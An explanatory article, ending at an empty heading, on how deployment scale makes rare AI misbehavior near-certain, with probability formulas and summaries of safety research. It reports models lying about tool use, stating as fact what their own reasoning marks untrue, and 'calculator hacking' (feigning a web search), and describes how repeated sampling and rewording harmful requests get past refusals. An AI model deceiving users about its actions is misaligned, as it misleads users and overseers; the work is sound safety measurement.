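# How Deployment Scale Turns Rare AI Misbehavior into Near-Certain Events

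## The argument and its arithmetic

Developers test an AI system before they release it, but almost always on far fewer interactions than it will handle in use. An interaction can mean one query, one conversation or one step of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), depending on what is being counted. Misbehavior means any output or action that the developer or operator has ruled out, whether or not it causes harm. Examples include a chatbot explaining how to make a poison and a coding agent deleting files its user told it to leave alone. Some misbehavior is too rare to appear in any test of ordinary size but happens every day once the system is widely used.

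Suppose a system misbehaves once in a million interactions. A test of 3,000 interactions has only about a 0.3% chance of containing even one case. If the developer then releases the system and it handles a billion interactions, about a thousand of them will go wrong, even though the system and its failure rate are the same as in the test.

The same effect appears in everyday coincidences. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller named it the "law of truly large numbers" in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989), quoted in *Origin of ‘Littlewood’s Law of Miracles’*: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." They imagined a coincidence that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to each person on any given day. One person would wait about 2,700 years for it on average, but in a population of 250 million it would happen to 250 people a day,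 or close to 100,000 a year.

The parallel is loose in one respect, because Diaconis and Mosteller meant *any* outrageous thing, without specifying which, while the argument about AI usually concerns one named misbehavior. A large sample does not guarantee that a particular misbehavior will occur, since an event with probability zero won't occur in a sample of any size. The argument therefore requires a rate for that misbehavior as well as a large number of interactions.

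For language models, the modern statement of the argument comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues. Most of the group is based at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The paper observes that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. It gives two reasons why a test can miss a failure that later appears in use: real queries may differ in kind from test queries, or there may be more of them. To isolate the effect of numbers, the paper assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Its running example is a request for instructions to make chlorine gas, where each further attempt raises the probability that at least one attempt works. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, uses the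 example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. The jailbreak looks useless after failing thousands of times in a test, then works after perhaps a million attempts in real use. Most of the paper develops a method for forecasting such failures from small tests, but the underlying arithmetic is much older and simpler.

### From a rate to a risk

The rate per interaction, p, is the probability that one interaction drawn from a stated population contains the misbehavior, and n is the number of interactions. The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the n interactions contains the misbehavior.

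It is easiest to start from the opposite case. One interaction stays clean with probability 1 − p. Now assume independence: once one knows the rate, learning that one interaction went wrong gives no information about any other. Independent probabilities multiply, so two interactions both stay clean with probability (1 − p)², and all n stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Whatever probability is left over belongs to the cases with at least one misbehavior:

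aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, a simpler expression does nearly as well. The natural logarithm of 1 − p equals −p − p²/2 and further, still smaller terms. At one in a million the second term is two million times smaller than the first, so one can drop it, which turns (1 − p)^n into e^(−np):

aggregate risk ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

In this form, the risk depends only on the product of p and n. A million interactions at a rate of one in a million carry the same risk as a billion interactions at one in a billion.

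Jones and colleagues use a more general formula that gives each query its own elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model produces the misbehavior when it answers that query afresh. Their aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a fixed list of queries, this can differ from the single-rate result. But if future queries are drawn independently from the same population, each one's chance of producing the misbehavior is the population's average elicitation probability. The single-rate formula is then exact with that average as p, even if a few unusual queries account for nearly all the risk.

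For a rate of one in a million, the formula gives these values:

| Interactions (n) | Expected count (np) | Aggregate risk | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4.6 million | 4.6 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100% for any practical purpose | below 1 in 10^434 |

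The probability of at least one misbehavior never quite reaches 100%, so "certain" is shorthand for passing some threshold. If p is the rate of misbehavior per interaction, the probability reaches 95% after about 3/p interactions and 99% after about 4.6/p. At a rate of one in a million, the choice of threshold no longer matters by a billion interactions, because the probability of no misbehavior is less than 10^-434.

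The change from unlikely to nearly certain also happens over a fairly narrow range. If a misbehavior has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each interaction, the chance of seeing it at least once is 5% after about 51,000 interactions and 95% after 3 million, roughly sixty times as many. A deployment of a billion interactions is more than 300,000 times the size of a test of 3,000, so a misbehavior can go from unlikely to almost certain entirely within the range that the test did not cover.

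### Expected count and probability

The second column of the table, np, is the expected count, the average number of misbehaviors in n interactions. Readers can easily confuse it with the probability in the third column, as a well-known piece of popular mathematics shows. In 2004 the physicist Freeman Dyson described a "law of miracles" and credited it to the mathematician John Littlewood, but *Origin of ‘Littlewood’s Law of Miracles’* finds no such law in Littlewood's book and concludes that Dyson coined it. Dyson reckoned that a person notices about one event a second for eight hours a day. That is about 30,000 events a day, or about a million a month, so a one-in-a-million event should happen about once a month.

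"Once a month" is an average. If the events are independent, about 37% of months would bring no miracle, another 37% exactly one, and the remaining 26% two or more.

When np is small, the expected count and the probability of at least one misbehavior nearly agree. An expected count of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.095, so people reasonably use np as a shortcut for the risk. Around np = 1 the two diverge, because the count keeps growing in proportion to n while the probability has to stay below 1. The probability is practically 1 at both np = 50 and np = 1,000, but the count still distinguishes a deployment with 50 expected misbehaviors from one with 1,000. If misbehaviors are independent, the actual number in the second deployment would typically be within about 32 of 1,000.

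The expected count, np, is correct even when the interactions are not independent, because averages still add. The formula for the aggregate risk can fail in that case.

In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) conflate the expected number of harmful outputs with the probability of at least one. They take a million queries a day, each with a probability of at least one in a million of a harmful output, and correctly conclude that the model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. They then approximate the aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the rate and n is the number of queries, as nε = 1. The exact value at those numbers is 0.63. The approximation works only when nε is well below 1.

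The slip doesn't affect the paper's argument, which starts from models that answer billions of queries a day, where the risk is effectively 1. But it would mislead someone who runs a smaller service. At an expected count of one harmful output a day, about 134 days a year pass without any. An operator who believed the footnote's figure would wrongly take a single day without harmful output as proof that the true rate was lower than one in a million.

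Angell and colleagues also come close to demonstrating the compounding in a laboratory. They took 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and put them without any jailbreak to five openly available models whose developers had trained them to refuse. First they collected one answer per request, choosing the model's most likely word at each step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request at random, as chatbots ordinarily do, and had a second model judge which answers were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first round and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% in the second. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

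Those jumps are about what the formula predicts for small elicitation probabilities. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples. The samples are independent because each starts afresh from the same request to the same model. The judge's mistakes compound too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 samples it would mark as unsafe 63% of the requests that never produced a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, so the effect is probably real for the other models even if the exact percentages are a little high. Every request asked for something harmful, so the experiment doesn't measure the rate in ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless.

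### How large n has become

The best-documented large deployment is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI said the chatbot had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. A December report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), cites Bloomberg's account of an OpenAI press briefing, which put weekly users still above 1.2 billion and paying customers above 100 million. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023.

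User counts don't measure interactions, and the published message counts are older and less consistent. reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek report from August 2025 that draws on CNBC, reports that OpenAI counted more than 3 billion user messages a day. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's running tally, gives more than 2.5 billion and calls that OpenAI's latest official figure. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the vendor's page is the weaker source, but either supports "billions a day". The true number by late 2026 is probably higher. In August 2025, 3 billion messages among roughly 700 million weekly users came to about four per user per day. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send around 5 billion a day, though this is an extrapolation and not a reported count.

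At a round figure of 3 billion messages a day, a misbehavior that occurs in one message in a million would happen about 3,000 times a day. At one in a billion, the chance of at least one case on any given day is about 95%, by the rule of thumb. At one in a trillion, the chance of at least one case within a year is about two in three. Users also create 1.5 billion images a week, according to the OpenAI figure in Free Press Journal. If one in a million were forbidden, there would be 1,500 forbidden images a week.

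AI agents can now generate large numbers of interactions without large numbers of people. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed to publish regular figures on the agents at work on its own systems, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the first set. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company's monitoring system analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If each decision counts as an interaction, one company's internal work reached the bottom row of the table in about thirty days.

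This volume has also grown fast. According to Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, as reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. The number of steps may not have grown by the same factor, because the mix of models and tasks may have shifted. But if it grew by anything like that much, the chance of a given misbehavior occurring at least once in a month could have risen from 5% to 95% well within those nine months, even if its rate per step stayed the same.

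### Four premises

The multiplication itself is not open to dispute. Whether it describes a particular AI system depends on four premises, any of which can fail.

1. *A rate exists, and it is not far below 1/n.* There has to be a stable average over some stated population of interactions, and the number of interactions has to be large enough to bring it out. At a rate of one in 10^15, a year of 3 billion messages a day would carry a risk of only about 0.1%. Finding no failures in a test cannot by itself tell such a rate from one in a million. In the experiment of Angell and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B produced nothing harmful in 10,000 tries for more than four-fifths of the requests, and those requests may have elicitation probabilities of one in 50,000 or of practically zero.

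2. *The rate found in testing holds in deployment.* Jones and colleagues assume this outright. They add that queries from a trial release can bring a test closer to real use, but that such data do not help when usage changes over time. An error here can go in either direction, and no increase in n corrects it.

3. *One event matters.* The aggregate risk counts a deployment with a single misbehavior and a deployment with a million as the same outcome. Jones and colleagues justify their interest in it by pointing to high-stakes risks, "where even a single failure can be catastrophic". For rude replies or invented references the expected count, or simply the rate, is the more useful number, because the harm adds up gradually.

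4. *Interactions are independent.* The step from 1 − p to (1 − p)^n relies on this and on nothing else. Yet all the copies of a deployed model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and interactions with a shared cause can go wrong together or stay clean together, which leaves the expected count where it was and can make a clean record far more likely than the table suggests.

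## What a misbehavior rate per interaction measures

A rate of one misbehavior in a million interactions is an average over two sources of chance. The first is the query, since one user may want a recipe and the next may want help forging a check. The second is the model's answer, because a chatbot ordinarily picks each word partly at random and so can refuse a query, then answer the same query in full a minute later. Two systems with the same average can differ in who can trigger the misbehavior and in what it takes to fix it.

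### Elicitation probability

Jones and colleagues separate the two sources by holding the query fixed. Let x be one exact query, let o be an answer that the model samples for it, and let B(o) equal 1 if the answer contains the misbehavior and 0 if it does not. The elicitation probability of x is the average of B(o) over the answers the model might give:

p(x) = E[B(o)] = probability that B(o) = 1

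In practice, this is the share of answers that would go wrong if someone sent the same query a very large number of times, each time in a new conversation. The rate per interaction averages these probabilities over the traffic. If q(x) is the share of all queries that are exactly x, then

p = Σ q(x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over every query that users might send. The rate therefore describes a model together with its users. Suppose that only requests about poisons can produce the misbehavior. If such requests double as a share of traffic, the rate doubles, although nobody has touched the model. Only records of live traffic show what q(x) really is.

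A conventional safety test collects one answer per query, which gives very little information about p(x). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the failure rate measured from a single answer can only be 0 or 1. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that single-answer tests misclassify 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt, which brought agreement to 95%. Three answers are enough to learn what a model usually does with a prompt, but they usually miss rare failures, because a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% would still pass a three-answer test 97% of the time.

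The definition also depends on B, so an elicitation probability is always relative to the judge that decides which answers count. A lax judge can make a rare misbehavior look common. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test with 50 harmful requests and 100 answers to each. The share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the automatic judge. The judge that produced the 100% figure checked only for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack.

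### Two models with the same rate

Two models can have the same misbehavior rate of one in a million but different elicitation probabilities for individual queries. In the uniform model, every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. In the concentrated model, one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% and the rest have zero. Multiplying one in 10,000 by 1% gives the same average of one in a million.

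If users draw fresh queries from the same population and take one answer to each, the aggregate risk depends only on the average misbehavior rate, so it is the same for both models. The risk differs between them when somebody repeats a query.

| Chance of at least one misbehavior | Uniform model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| One random query, asked once | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
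| A million fresh queries, each asked once | 63% | 63% |
| One random query, asked a million times | 63% | 0.01% |
| A risky query, asked 100 times | 0.01% (any query) | 63% |

The bottom row follows from the 1% elicitation probability. All 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, so at least one succeeds with probability 63%. A user of the uniform model would need about a million attempts for the same chance. The row above it favors the concentrated model, because someone who picks a query at random almost always picks one that never elicits misbehavior, however often they repeat it. This offers little protection against misuse, because people who want a forbidden answer choose their queries deliberately and tend to try again after a refusal.

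The concentrated model is much easier to repair if its risky queries have something recognizable in common. Its developer can block them with a filter or train the model to refuse them, and the rate drops from one in a million to zero. Blocking one query in 10,000 in the uniform model would lower its rate by only 0.01%, so its developer would have to check the answers instead, or retrain the model more broadly. If the concentrated model's risky queries are thousands of unrelated sentences, finding them all could be as hard as fixing the uniform model.

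The distinction also affects how a tester should divide 300,000 answers between new queries and repeats. Asking 300,000 different queries once each gives a 26% chance of seeing at least one misbehavior in either model. Asking 3,000 queries 100 times each still gives 26% for the uniform model but only 17% for the concentrated one, because most of the repeats go to queries that can't fail. The repeats do give information about which queries carry the risk. Jones and colleagues measure this with the behavior frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1%, it is zero for the uniform model and one in 10,000 for the concentrated model.

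### Asking real models 10,000 times

Real models seem to lie between these two extremes. The best evidence is the repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues. These are its results for all five models, where a greedy answer is one in which the model always picks its likeliest next word:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
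|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a request has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 or more, 10,000 answers will usually include the misbehavior at least once. Based on the right-hand column, roughly three-quarters of the requests probably have elicitation probabilities of around one in 10,000 or higher for Llama-3.1-8B, while most are lower for Olmo-3-7B.

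The increase from the left column to the right comes from both drawing more answers per request and switching from greedy decoding to random sampling. Greedy decoding removes chance from the answer, so a request that would go wrong in 30% of random answers can still look safe. A single random answer per request would have been a fairer starting point. Angell and colleagues find that the share of requests with a harmful answer rises steadily as they draw more samples, so the number of tries accounts for a good part of the increase.

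Sampling more answers per request can reverse the ranking of two models. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond about 1,000 answers per request it gave them to more. This pattern would be expected if Qwen2.5-7B has more requests with fairly high elicitation probabilities and Llama-3.1-8B has more with low ones. A single number per model could not show the reversal, and a buyer who compared the two on a short test would have picked Llama-3.1-8B, which does worse under persistent questioning.

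The risk also depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without any attempt to trick the target models. They then estimated the probability that each version would elicit a harmful answer, using importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10^−12 for the original and 1.5 × 10^−3, about 300 million times higher, for a version that used the word "belittle".

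Picking the largest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but a direct check also found increases. It used 100 of the requests, with 100 answers to each. When the worst rewording replaced the original, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B.

An elicitation probability therefore applies to one exact wording and may be a poor guide to other ways of asking for the same thing. A developer who repaired the concentrated model by blocking exact wordings would miss similar ones. A user who rephrases after each refusal may get through sooner than one who repeats the same sentence. The experiment covered only single questions to small models that answer without reasoning first, so it can't show how large these effects are in the reasoning models and agents that companies now deploy.

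### From an exponential to a power law

If elicitation probabilities vary this much, the results of repeated sampling should follow a different curve from the one for a single query. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what that curve is. Their starting point was a puzzle. For one prompt with elicitation probability p(x), the chance that k independent attempts all miss is (1 − p(x))^k. This falls exponentially, since every further attempt multiplies it by the same number. Yet two earlier groups, one working on mathematics problems and the other on jailbreaks, had averaged success over many prompts and found a slower pattern, a power law. The remaining gap to full success shrank in proportion to k^−b for some constant b, so that each *doubling* of the attempts multiplied it by the same number. (Strictly, the quantity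 that follows the power law is the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly equal to the gap once the gap is small.)

A simple case shows how both can be true. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 50%, the chance of no success is 1 in 1,024 after 10 attempts and below 1 in 10^30 after 100. In a large set of prompts whose elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is also 50%, but the expected share with no success after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 1 in 11 after 10 attempts and 1 in 101 after 100. Prompts with high elicitation probabilities usually succeed within a few attempts. Those still without a success are mostly prompts with probabilities below about 1/k, and their number shrinks slowly as k grows.

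Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent b depends on how elicitation probabilities are distributed near zero. If their density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the gap falls as k^−b, and under mild conditions the converse also holds. The even spread has b = 1. At b = 0.5, more prompts have very low probabilities than in the even spread, and halving the gap takes four times as many attempts.

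Their data fit this account. The data came from Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems and from jailbreak attempts on four systems with 159 harmful prompts. Success on each prompt followed the exponential curve, while the average across prompts followed a power law in most cases. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attackers succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts. With no group of very resistant prompts to slow it, average success rose faster than any power law.

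This result is consistent with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. The power law applies when someone repeatedly tries each prompt on a fixed list. In a deployment where each interaction is a newly drawn query, the chance of seeing no misbehavior still falls exponentially. A tester who applied the exponential curve to a fixed list, assuming that all prompts were alike, would expect the last resistant prompts to produce misbehavior far sooner than they do.

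It is also unclear whether ordinary traffic has the same shape near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the pattern may arise partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in results that look like power laws.

### Non-zero and non-negligible probabilities

Some arguments for inevitability rely on the claim that a language model gives every possible output some probability above zero, rather than on measurement. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own theoretical framework, that if a behavior has any probability above zero, prompts exist that can elicit it, with a probability that increases with prompt length. But the proof assumes the non-zero probability and does not establish it.

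Whether the premise holds depends on how the model picks its words. At each step a language model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of token v = e^(s(v)/τ) / Σ e^(s(u)/τ)

Here s(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over all tokens u, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Since e to any power is positive, no token has a probability of exactly zero. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls such a distribution "dense" for this reason. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, give a toy example with three tokens that score 3, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives them probabilities of 71%, 26%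 and 3.5%. At a temperature of 0.1, the last token's probability falls to about one in 10 trillion but stays above zero. A whole answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so under full sampling every finite text is possible, unless the computer rounds a very small probability down to zero.

Many systems, though, choose tokens from only part of the distribution. Greedy decoding gives the most likely token probability 1 and all others 0. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes truncated sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (a setting unrelated to the misbehavior rate).

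Some companies make truncation compulsory. According to its developer documentation, Moonshot AI fixes top-p at 0.95 for Kimi K2.6, although its older Kimi K2 series defaults to 1.0, which removes nothing. Xiaomi also forces top-p to 0.95 when its MiMo-V2.6 models reason before answering, whatever value the customer requests, according to its *Model Hyperparameters*. The claim that every output has some probability is therefore false for models with this fixed setting.

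Truncation can greatly change a misbehavior rate. Suppose the first word of an answer decides whether the model refuses, and the refusing word has a probability of 97% and the complying word 3%. At a top-p of 0.95, the refusing word reaches the 95% threshold alone, so the complying word is excluded and the chance of compliance drops from 3% to zero. If the refusing word instead has 94%, the complying word 4% and other words the last 2%, the complying word is kept and its chance rises slightly, to 4.1%. A rate measured under one sampling rule therefore may not apply to a model deployed under another.

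Truncation is a poor safety measure, however, because it selects tokens by probability and ignores meaning. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often it would have excluded the tokens that human writers chose. It excluded about 4% of them at a top-p of 0.95, about 8% at 0.9, and about 18% when only the ten most likely tokens were kept. So truncation removes plenty of harmless text, and it leaves in any harmful text in which each word is fairly likely given the words before it. It would make a misbehavior impossible only by excluding every wording of it, and there are usually a great many.

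Full sampling guarantees only that the probability is above zero, and it could still be as tiny as 10^−500. A service with 3 billion messages a day handles about 10^12 a year, so its expected count would then be about 10^−488 a year. No deployment that anyone could build would be large enough to make the event likely.

Probabilities like 10^−500 are ordinary for exact texts. If each token in a 500-token answer had a 10% chance, the whole answer had a probability of 10^−500. A model can produce an answer that improbable every time someone asks it a question, because there are a vast number of possible answers. The rate of a misbehavior is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would count as that misbehavior, so the tiny probability of one particular harmful paragraph is almost no guide to the rate.

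Phi-4's two estimates show that the wordings people use matter much more here than whether the probability of a harmful answer is above zero. If all 3 billion messages a day were the original question about gender, an elicitation probability of 5 × 10^−12 would produce about one harmful answer every 67 days. If they were all the "belittle" version, there would be about 4.5 million harmful answers a day.

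### What counts as one interaction

A rate also needs a unit, and the choice can change the reported number by many orders of magnitude. Take a chatbot that misbehaves in one message in a million. Suppose that a message has 500 tokens, a conversation has 10 messages, and a user sends four messages a day. If messages go wrong independently, the same behavior gives these rates:

| Unit | Rate |
|---|---|
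| Token | 1 in 500 million |
| Message | 1 in a million |
| Conversation | 1 in 100,000 |
| User, over a year | about 1 in 700 |

None of these is more correct than the others, and a company that wanted to look safe could choose the top row. A person deciding whether to use the chatbot for a year would want the bottom one. For an agent, the natural unit may be the step or the whole task. If an agent misbehaved once in a million steps and the steps were independent, about one in 5,000 tasks of 200 steps would include a misbehavior. In practice, an agent's steps are often not independent.

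If misbehaviors aren't independent across messages, the rate per message gives only a range for the rate per conversation. For a conversation of m messages with a rate of p per message, that range runs from p to m × p. The rate per conversation is close to m × p when misbehaviors are scattered, with no more than one in any conversation. It equals p when every message in a bad conversation is bad, as might happen after a jailbreak that works on the opening message. In the example, between one conversation in a million and one in 100,000 contains a misbehavior, even though the number of bad messages is the same across that range. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own measurements. If truncation excluded 4% of human tokens independently, about 98% of 100-token passages would contain at least one excluded token, but exclusions can depend on each other, so the token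 rate doesn't determine the passage rate.

The expected count is correct in any unit as long as the rate and the number of interactions use the same one. The units are easy to mix up. Someone who multiplied a rate of one in 100,000 conversations by 3 billion *messages* a day would predict 30,000 misbehaviors a day instead of 3,000.

Benchmark results are open to the same confusion. The 17.9% that Angell and colleagues report for Olmo-3-7B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer out of 10,000. The share of *answers* that were harmful could be as low as 0.0018%, if each of those requests produced just one, or in principle as high as 17.9%, if they produced nothing else. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* likewise notes that, in its own test, the share of requests broken within 100 attempts does not by itself estimate the probability of failure per answer. A result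 of 50% there would fit anything from one harmful answer in 200 to one in two.

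## Misbehavior rates measured in real use

A developer has to sample and grade real conversations to learn how often its model misbehaves in ordinary use. The most detailed published figures come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They wanted to forecast a new model's rate of misbehavior before its release, then check the forecast against what happened.

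Their method, deployment simulation, reuses old conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation through that message, and discard the rest. The new model then writes its own reply. Another OpenAI model grades the replies, using a separate set of instructions for each type of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's replies to real users.

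For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the group tracked 20 categories in about 700,000 real conversations. The table shows ten of those categories. A turn is one reply by the model. The last column is the realized rate multiplied by a billion turns.

| Category | Previous model (per 100,000 turns) | Forecast | Realized rate | Expected count in a billion turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 3.2 million |
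| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 2.1 million |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.1 million |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 390,000 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 352,000 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 321,000 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 159,000 |
| Reinforcing delusional or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 52,000 |
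| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 46,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 37,000 |

These rates are far higher than one in a million. Even unsafe help with self-harm, the rarest misbehavior on the list, occurred about once in 27,000 turns. At that rate, the chance of at least one case passes 95% after about 81,000 turns. ChatGPT handles that many messages in two or three seconds if it handles about 3 billion a day.

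The rates may not hold for all of ChatGPT. The sample covers only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex. The last column therefore describes a billion turns like those sampled, and multiplying the rates by ChatGPT's total traffic would give only a guess.

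Nineteen of the 20 categories add up to about 1,442 flags per 100,000 turns. This total excludes the category for cases where the model mentions in its reasoning that it is in a test, which is not misbehavior in itself. One reply can receive several flags, so the share of replies with at least one is between one in 310 and one in 69. Many of the flags are for mild misbehavior, such as presenting an uncertain answer as certain.

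The lowest rates are also the least precise. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means at most about 26 flagged replies in 700,000, so chance alone could easily move it by a fifth. The grader's mistakes also distort low rates more. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000, false alarms would make up more than a quarter of the self-harm rate.

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress measure exposure, meaning how often the model faces situations it could handle badly. It may handle nearly all of them well. The rate of 5.2 per 100,000 for reinforcing delusional beliefs, by contrast, counts bad replies. Suppose that only users who hold such beliefs can receive such a reply. If they sent one message in 1,000, the model would have reinforced those beliefs in about 5% of its replies to them. If they sent one in 10,000, it would have done so in about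 half.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across three releases and 20 categories. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will score well. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates, which require no simulation.

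Williams and colleagues registered this comparison in advance, predicting that simulation would do better than assuming no change, but it did not. They scored each method by how surprising the real counts would be if its forecast were true. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Calculator hacking accounts for most of the average shortfall, and without it the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

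The group improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but froze the new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. It later found that someone had entered the previous model's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made simulation look better, and the group corrected it in the published result.

Simulation did better at predicting which way a rate would move. On this task, the researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The larger gap among big changes is partly a product of hindsight, since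 a developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change a lot.

Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed were about extremism. OpenAI had deliberately filled these tests with difficult prompts, but every model gave 0.0% unsafe answers, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. In real traffic, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6, or 46,000 per billion.

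### The worst miss

Calculator hacking is a form of cheating in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before that model's release. Calculator hacking was the only new type of misbehavior they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic of the period.

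For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the realized rate was 35.2. Over a billion turns, that is 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the forecast was for a decrease, but the rate rose. A developer who assumed no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3 instead of about 21.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, using openings from its own real conversations. The users and the model were now the same as in deployment, so any remaining difference came from the simulated environment, which turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the software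 that runs ChatGPT, and have since fixed this.

In many categories, the misbehavior rate also varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of the variation. Either way, a single rate for a model is an average over a period, and the next month's rate may differ.

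### What a million conversations can miss

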